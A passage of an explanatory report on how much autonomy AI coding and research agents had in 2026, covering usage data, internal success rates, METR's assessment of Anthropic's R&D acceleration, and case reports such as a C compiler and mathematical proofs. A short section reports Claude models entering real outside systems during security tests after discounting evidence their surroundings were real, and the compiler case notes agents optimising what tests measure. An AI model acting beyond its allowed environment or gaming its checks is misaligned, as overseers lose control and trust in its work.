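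Johnston and colleagues also estimated how long an experienced person would need to do the tasks users gave Codex. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take a person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The share with at least one request that would take an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

The requests themselves probably became longer. Sending more requests of the same kind would also raise these shares, but it can't explain the whole increase. If all users were alike, each would have had to send about 14 times as many requests to bring the eight-hour share up to 25.6%. That would also have raised the one-hour share to nearly 100%, well above the actual 70%.

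The hours are much less certain than the trend. GPT-5 mini, a small model, estimated them from requests in a 0.1% sample of individual accounts that had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Johnston and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 competitive programming problems, where its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. Those problems are short and self-contained, so the test can't show whether the model can distinguish an eight-hour project from a three-hour one. The figures also cover the tasks people requested, whether or not Codex finished them.

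### Why minutes and days don't contradict each other

METR's time horizon of about a work week is compatible with public Claude Code logs in which fewer than one turn in a thousand lasts an hour. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, while the logs record how long the agent runs.

Suppose a developer uses ten prompts to give an agent a job that would take a person five hours, and the agent works for four minutes on each prompt. The log records ten four-minute turns, but the same job would count as a five-hour task in METR's suite.

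The logs also include everything people ask for, such as saving a change or explaining a function, and most of those requests take seconds. An agent with a 40-hour time horizon could still have a median turn of 20 seconds because most of its users' requests are small.

### Whether people give agents too little autonomy

Anthropic concluded in February that there is a "deployment overhang," meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its case was the contrast between METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and the 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes in Claude Code. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason from one measure to the other, but in the main text it concludes that together they suggest an overhang. The footnote is right, and the comparison does little to support the claim.

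Anthropic also argued that better models alone would have made the longest turns jump with each release, but they grew smoothly. On this view, existing models could already do more than people asked of them. But users may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, so better models could also produce smooth growth. The product and its users were also changing during this period.

Anthropic's data on its own staff is more relevant. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Newer models could explain both changes, in which case autonomy would only have kept pace with capability. The success rate also relies on Claude's own judgment of which tasks were hardest and which succeeded.

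Claude also classified tool calls from other companies' agents, rating 73% as having a person involved in some way and only 0.8% as irreversible. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share may be lower than 73%. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), so if there is an overhang, it is not simply because people watch the hardest work most closely.

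A better test would give agents the same jobs under more and less supervision and compare the results. The closest evidence is mixed. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that people can stop approving each command with little loss of safety if something else checks the commands, but it doesn't show that an agent would do as well with no check.

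Baumann and colleagues found that when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users kept, a scanner detected 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate when people and agents shared the writing. This doesn't prove that less supervision caused the difference, because a third of all the weaknesses the scanner found were of a single type, and the projects people leave entirely to agents may differ from those they share.

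People can also have good reasons to give an agent less freedom than it could handle. If it succeeds nine times in ten but the tenth attempt sends thousands of wrong invoices, a careful owner will keep checking its work before approving it. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them, none of which a more capable model provides by itself.

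They also found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy people reported giving agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1%. Two people using the same agent for the same kind of work may therefore supervise it very differently. Some users are probably too cautious and others not cautious enough, but an average for all users doesn't show this.

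Some overhang is likely for work that is easy to check and undo, but the evidence doesn't establish one for agents in general. The limit on delegation may also be shifting from how much people trust agents to how much time they have to review the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

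## How agents perform on real work inside companies

Usage records are good evidence of how much work people give agents, but weaker evidence of how often that work succeeds. In 2026 some AI companies began to publish agents' success rates on their own staff's work, and OpenAI released the most detail. It published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a second *Research acceleration* report in November. Both cover jobs that the company's researchers needed done anyway, rather than tasks that testers had invented or simplified.

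### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI had an AI agent classify what happened when researchers gave work to coding agents. It grouped tasks by the estimated time each would take a person, and counted only tasks for which it found evidence of the outcome. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group still involved at least one human intervention.

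The November report used an updated method and gave success rates for work that agents completed without intervention. The main results appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Monitoring may suit agents because a problem in a training run often produces a clear sign, such as a crash. Code for running models has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, which is harder to check.

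In September, OpenAI left tasks with unclear outcomes out of these percentages. If 35 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 41 clearly fail and 24 are unclear, the published rate is 35 ÷ 76, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 59%, depending on how the unclear tasks turned out. Two other weaknesses are that OpenAI relied on an AI classifier and that no outside body has audited the results.

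A larger problem is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose they delegate only monitoring and code for running models, and agents always succeed at 79% of the first and 25% of the second. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of requests, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could also have lowered the success rate, because the September report found that researchers delegated higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on.

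Agents almost certainly improved, since tests with fixed tasks recorded large gains over the same period. But OpenAI's figures can't show how much of the doubling from 23% to 46% came from better agents rather than better choices about which tasks to give them.

### The "research intern" and what it does

In September OpenAI also announced that it had an "automated research intern," a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

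The definition doesn't include a success rate, and OpenAI judged for itself that it had met the goal. The success rates reported in November for tasks of up to eight hours don't show whether agents can do jobs of several days, but they do suggest how much direction the intern needs. In October, a researcher who gave an agent a four-to-eight-hour task would have had to help it or accept failure about two times in three.

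OpenAI's figures for running time sound more dramatic. Before June, agents in its research organization ran for fewer hours than people worked. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 "agent-workdays" (eight hours of running time each) for every workday of human labor. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the November report put the average at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

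Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that 3.1 agent-workdays don't amount to a 3.1-fold gain in productivity. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds at least a workday to the total even if nothing goes wrong, and six hours of agent work count the same whether the agent succeeds or fails.

Changes in how researchers get help are better evidence that agents have taken over some human work. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the requests moved to.

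Agents took over much less of the judgment. High-level planning made up very little of their output in the September report, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop." They said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than the agents at coming up with ideas.

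Google reached a more cautious conclusion about its own research in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety report published in October 2026. The report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

Both companies could be right about their own work, because speeding up one part of a project does little to speed up the rest. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and agents make it ten times as fast, the project still takes 64% of its original time, an overall speedup of about 1.6 times. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only about 1.7 times. A project that spends most of its time waiting for computing power would gain even less.

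### A comparison with the forecasts

The technology writer Ramez Naam used the new company data to argue that popular forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He compared the task length that the forecasts imply with the length that agents can finish with 80% reliability inside OpenAI and Google. The data on Google's internal work came from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

The forecasts in Naam's main comparison are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks. Forecasters convert a model's ECI score into a METR time horizon. For matching models, the converted horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and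 114 times as long as Google's.

Naam also estimated that the 80% horizon of the most capable models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Success at OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. This is why agents with a 12-minute horizon could finish 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. A rough calculation shows the effect by fitting METR's logistic curve to the two success rates for each month, using 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups of tasks on a logarithmic scale.

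| Horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the shortest tasks in the calculation. Still, the October estimate of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply.

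The calculation is also relevant to Naam's claim that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. Between March and October, the 80% horizon barely changed, but the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold, doubling roughly every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but much closer to it than the 80% trend is. So agents may have improved a good deal at longer tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones, and a chart of the 80% horizon alone would not show most of that improvement.

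### Why the figures are so far apart

Naam blames the gap mainly on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. Testers prefer tasks that software can mark as right or wrong, so benchmarks leave out much of the messiness of real work. METR gives the same warning about its own tasks.

The two kinds of data may also measure human time differently. METR mostly times contractors who are new to the code. Suppose a contractor needs eight hours for a repair that a researcher on the project could make in two. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the researcher's time, METR would count the repair as an eight-hour task and OpenAI would count it as a two-hour task. That alone would produce a fourfold difference in the measured horizons of equally capable agents.

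The two measures also treat help differently. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, while a researcher may type one vague sentence and explain the rest when the agent asks. OpenAI's unaided success rate excludes any job that needed an intervention, even if the researcher only had to supply information they had forgotten to include.

Naam lists three objections from others: the ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible.

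A similar gap appears without any conversion from the ECI. METR's own update found that recent models can finish tasks that take people about a work week, with 50% success. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier as an illustration, a 40-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about 8 hours at 80%, which is 40 times the 12 minutes at OpenAI.

The objection about Anthropic is hard to test because, as Naam complains, the company hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is far higher than OpenAI's 35%, but it covers only coding, and neither company's figures are audited.

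Impossible tasks could explain much of the result at 80%. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug when the real problem is a faulty machine, or to get an improvement from an idea that doesn't work. If 15% of requests are impossible and the agent succeeds at 90% of the others, its overall success rate is 76.5%, so it has no 80% horizon, however short the tasks are. It needs to succeed at only 59% of the possible tasks to reach 50% overall. Impossible requests could also keep the 80% horizon almost unchanged while the 50% horizon grows.

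To learn how close agents are to human reliability, OpenAI would need to measure how often its researchers succeed at the same requests without agents. An agent that finishes 76% of short tasks is close to the researchers' own rate if they finish 85%, but far below it if they finish 99%.

Naam's comparison is strong evidence against using METR's horizons to predict how long an agent can work unaided on a company's own projects, but much weaker evidence that agents are improving slowly. The ratio of 33 reflects differences in tasks, timing and human help as well as any real shortfall in ability, and the published figures don't separate these factors.

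### Whether agents save time

Even a reliable count of finished tasks doesn't show whether agents save time, because people have to write the requests, check the results and redo the failures. For example, an agent might finish a researcher's three-hour task 46% of the time, leaving the researcher to do the whole task when it fails. If writing the request and checking the result take 20 minutes, delegating takes the researcher an average of 117 minutes. If they take 90 minutes, the average is 187 minutes, seven minutes longer than working alone.

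In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterward they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, but its results no longer describe current tools. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer data suggest that more recent models speed developers up materially. METR also concluded that it could no longer rely on this kind of trial to measure the speedup.

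Some developers declined to join the follow-up study, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. The study therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so its raw results probably understate the speedup.

Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes time per task a misleading measure. Three tasks might take 40 minutes each by hand, or two hours in total. With agents, they might take 60 minutes each, but if the agents run at the same time, the developer finishes all three in an hour. The agents would still look slower when measured by time per task.

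Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's own estimates. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed and value can differ because people may use AI for extra work that is quick but not worth much. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of even the lower estimates.

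Counting code doesn't rely on anyone's impressions, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code per person as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much of the eightfold increase might represent real output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about quality may also be wrong, since an agent adds more code by copying the same date calculation into six files than by writing it once.

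### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to measure whether this help was making Anthropic's models improve faster. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine its data and interview its staff. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

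METR published the results on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, information on computing power and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up research. Brinsa adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that this access ran from 12 August to 29 October and exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

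Most of the METR team agreed that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure. The doubling surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

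The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the spread of difficulty among benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Progress at Anthropic had also been fairly slow just before late 2025, which could make the later pace look faster by comparison.

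With public models alone, the data could fit a single jump in ability around Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace. Adding the newer, unreleased internal models made a lasting change in pace look more likely. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which also let it include models the company never released.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup by October 2026. That percentage was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One employee told METR that AI had made it practical to try many ideas that would once have taken a day or two each to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

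Employees also estimated their own gains in informal emoji polls. On average, they said the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, experiments would still have to wait for computing power, and many would produce nothing worth keeping.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. It also listed important evidence that it could not discuss, and reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

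Because of the redactions, readers can't check whether the hidden evidence supports a doubling better than the public index does. They have to trust METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal," as METR acknowledged. METR kept control of its methods and findings, and its conclusion could still be right. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but he defended them as commercially necessary.

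### Judging a threshold when the tests run out

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. The most concrete tests are becoming less useful for measuring that pace. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its task-based evaluations had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). The company still concluded that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but with less confidence than before.

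Staff surveys can't easily replace the tests. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of employees who used the company's model. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty estimating such things accurately.

Anthropic also has an index of who leads its research work. On that index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad request, under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The index weights each task by the time it would take a person, but it relies partly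 on Claude's own ratings.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

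METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra went further in a separate post, which Mowshowitz quotes. She concluded from reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

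Part of the disagreement may arise because one side measures how much AI has sped up research, while the other measures the total speedup. Suppose Anthropic's models are improving exactly twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic could then correctly say that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, even though an outside observer would be right that the pace had doubled.

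Under Anthropic's policy, a doubling of the overall pace counts only if it is sustained and automated research plausibly caused much of it. METR's estimates come close to meeting the conditions on both the pace and AI's share in it. Whether the faster pace will last depends partly on models Anthropic has not yet built, so the company has to rely on a forecast or wait until the acceleration is well under way.

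## Case reports of agents working for days or in large teams

Agents have completed some projects far larger than the tasks in most benchmarks. Companies usually describe these projects in case reports, each covering one project. How much autonomy a project shows depends on what people did before, during and after the run, and on how long the agents ran alone.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler had to be able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Carlini specified a few features of the design and left the rest to the agents, which had no internet access.

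The team had no lead agent. Each agent chose a task and claimed it by writing a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. After finishing its task, an agent merged its work with the others' changes and gave up its claim. A loop then started a new session with an empty context window. Some agents had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code.

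The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. With 16 agents, that averages less than three hours per session, so each new session depended on the code and notes from earlier ones. The agents read about 14 tokens for every token they wrote, and Carlini notes that they spent significant time working out where the project stood.

Nobody approved the agents' commands, so each agent was close to level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. But Carlini still intervened, by changing the agents' surroundings instead of typing corrections. He put most of his effort into tests and feedback. He collected existing compiler tests, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks on every change.

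His most important intervention came when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Until then, each had worked on a different failing test or small program. The kernel was one huge job, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini's solution was a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler he could trust, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault involved the files built with the agents' compiler, and the test could narrow it down by recompiling some of them with GCC. This let the agents fix different bugs at the same time.

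The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code, could build Linux for three types of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It also had serious defects. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. The parts that turn a compiler's output into a finished program were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's versions for the demonstration. On ordinary PC processors, the compiler also relied on GCC for a small piece of startup code, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed.

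Chris Lattner, a compiler expert whose projects include LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). In Lattner's view, AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. This fits how Carlini divided the work, since he chose the goal and decided what counted as working.

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and a person would need far longer to write such a compiler. The agents could still complete the project because they did it as thousands of smaller tasks, and a failed session cost only about $10. They had no internet access, but the model had probably learned a good deal about compilers from public code in pretraining.

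### A search for new enzymes

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists."

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a run in which scientists gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 a single brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA). For each task, one agent planned and did the work while a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input. The often-quoted figure of about 950 agents comes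 from the run's 949 agent sessions, which did not necessarily happen at the same time.

The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to people for review. The announced system came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye." Before reporting the pattern, the agent counted the repeats, checked whether they matched any known system and looked for earlier papers about them.

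Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the cell makes a set of distinct short RNAs from the repeats. They had not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knew what the system does.

The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre disputed that the finding was new. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reported his claim that he had described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quoted him as calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by his former colleagues at the University of Copenhagen. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times,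 2026) reported Anthropic's reply that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them.

That reply addresses copying but not human guidance. People chose the type of enzyme and the database, and the same Anthropic group trains Claude in biology. Still, the brief as described was too broad to lead an agent to this cluster of enzymes on its own, since the search turned up about 200,000 of them. The full instructions and logs would be better evidence than either side's account.

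If Mestre is right, Claude was not the first to find the result. That doesn't show how independently Claude worked, because an agent that rediscovers an unpublished result without help has done the same work as one that finds it first.

### A proof on the third day

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) gave its agents a problem with a much more definite end, the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture, open since the late 2000s, concerns whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster on random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains how this question can be restated as one about polynomials.

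Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits. If it reads the string T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T, with values between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives this example with four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

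Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, while the influence of x₃ is only 0.01. The conjecture is that any polynomial that varies appreciably has at least one fairly influential bit, however many bits there are. If so, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential bit and working out the remaining polynomial, until the result hardly depends on the unread bits. PSI's proof puts the largest influence at roughly 1/d⁶ or more for a polynomial of degree d, so the ordinary computer needs only polynomially more reads than the quantum one.

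PSI's research system ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. It completed a proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice.

People did much of the preparatory work for PSI's proof, which builds on ideas from several mathematicians. Guy Blanc, Li-Yang Tan and two colleagues had already settled a special case of the conjecture's prediction about quantum computers in August 2026. People also did much of the work after the proof was written, reading it, sending comments and writing a shorter explanation for experts. InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) adds that Jim Halverson, one of the project's leaders, checked the proof and that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version.

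Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he accepted the proof before he understood it himself, because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had understood it. He doesn't know how much PSI's research system added to what the model could do alone, so the result is strong evidence of what the two can do together, but not that a team of agents was necessary. Aaronson also thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

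### An algorithm with "no human input"

In October 2026 a model at Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science since 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on-off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches. The solver must find out whether any setting meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n:

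running time = 2^O(n × log log n ÷ √log n)

Only a proof can confirm this, because the advantage appears too slowly to detect by timing the algorithm. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent doesn't fall to half of n until there are about 10⁷⁷ switches.

According to the provenance statement for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model produced the core algorithm with 14 million output tokens "and no human input." That is a tenth of the compiler team's output tokens. Researchers later worked with Claude on the presentation, and human understanding of the paper is still listed on the paper's page as "some parts."

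"No human input" describes only the search for the algorithm, not the training of the model or the writing of the paper, and someone had to set the model to work. The statement also doesn't include how many other runs or problems the model tried. But OpenAI's model found a similar algorithm on the same day, so the success probably didn't depend on one lucky run or one company's scaffold.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem stated in its file, but a person or another program has to check that this theorem matches the one in the paper. At Anthropic, AI models did that check, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The running time in OpenAI's Lean proof is slightly slower than the one in its paper, but it is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Volunteers soon did some of the remaining work. One read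 both companies' formal statements by hand, and another used Claude to help connect the theoretical machine in the Lean proofs to the ordinary kind of computer in the papers.

Explaining the result has taken much longer than finding it. OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable," and a team spent ten days rewriting it. Three academics, including the two who proposed the hypothesis, are leading an examination that may continue into 2027. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

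### Agents that acted outside their tests

Agents can also have more autonomy than anyone meant to give them, because they may be able to reach systems that their supervisors believe they can't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further unintended actions on real websites. These had minimal impact, and the company considers them much less severe.

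### What the successful projects had in common

The compiler team and both proof systems had a check that did not depend on another agent's opinion. The enzyme search had only a second agent's review during the run, and its result is the least settled of the four because computer analysis of a database can't determine what an enzyme does in a living virus.

Agents also tend to do well on what the check measures and less well on the rest. Carlini found that the tests had to be nearly perfect or Claude would solve the wrong problem. His tests mostly checked whether programs compiled and ran correctly. The compiler became good at that, but the programs it produced stayed slow, even though he had assigned an agent to make them faster. Similarly, Lean accepts a correct proof even if it is hard to read.

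The compiler and the enzyme search were also easy to divide, so the agents could work on separate failing tests or separate groups of proteins without waiting for one another. The clearest evidence that this mattered comes from the trouble with the Linux kernel, where the same 16 agents got stuck when the work was one large job and made progress again once Carlini had divided it. Controlled comparisons of teams and single agents also suggest that being able to divide the work matters. Less is known about the proofs, but with a reliable checker, a system can try many approaches and discard the failures even if it can't divide the proof into parts.

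In all four projects, people chose a goal clear enough for agents to pursue for a long time. The agent that noticed the DNA repeats showed some judgment about what was worth following up. But people had already decided to look for new enzyme systems, and they later chose which findings deserved laboratory work.

### Failed attempts and missing comparisons

A single confirmed success shows that agents can do a kind of work, but not how often they succeed. Companies have little reason to publish a three-day run that produced nothing. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson describes OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results at once. That would be a success rate of 74% if the company had tried 500 problems, but under 4% if it had tried 10,000. Aaronson assumes that OpenAI must have tried the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which was not among the 372.

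Carlini's report is better evidence of progress than most case reports, because he had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. This is good evidence, although it comes from one project, and a better scaffold could account for part of the improvement.

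Case reports also rarely have a comparison group. Nobody tested whether a single agent with $20,000 worth of tokens and Carlini's tests could write an equally good compiler, perhaps more slowly, or what a team of biologists could do with the same database and laboratory.

Some reports compare agents with people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a project in which Claude models worked autonomously to design small proteins that attach to chosen targets, and beat human experts on some targets. Designing such a protein from scratch has historically taken months per target. But in one mode Anthropic gave the models up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 chips over a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 chips running nonstop. The experts would need the same amount of computing time for a comparison to separate the agents' skill from the effect of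 that computing power.

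## Why experts disagree about how close these systems are to general capability

In September 2026, within days of GPT-6 Astra's announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, concluded that the same model was still far from general.

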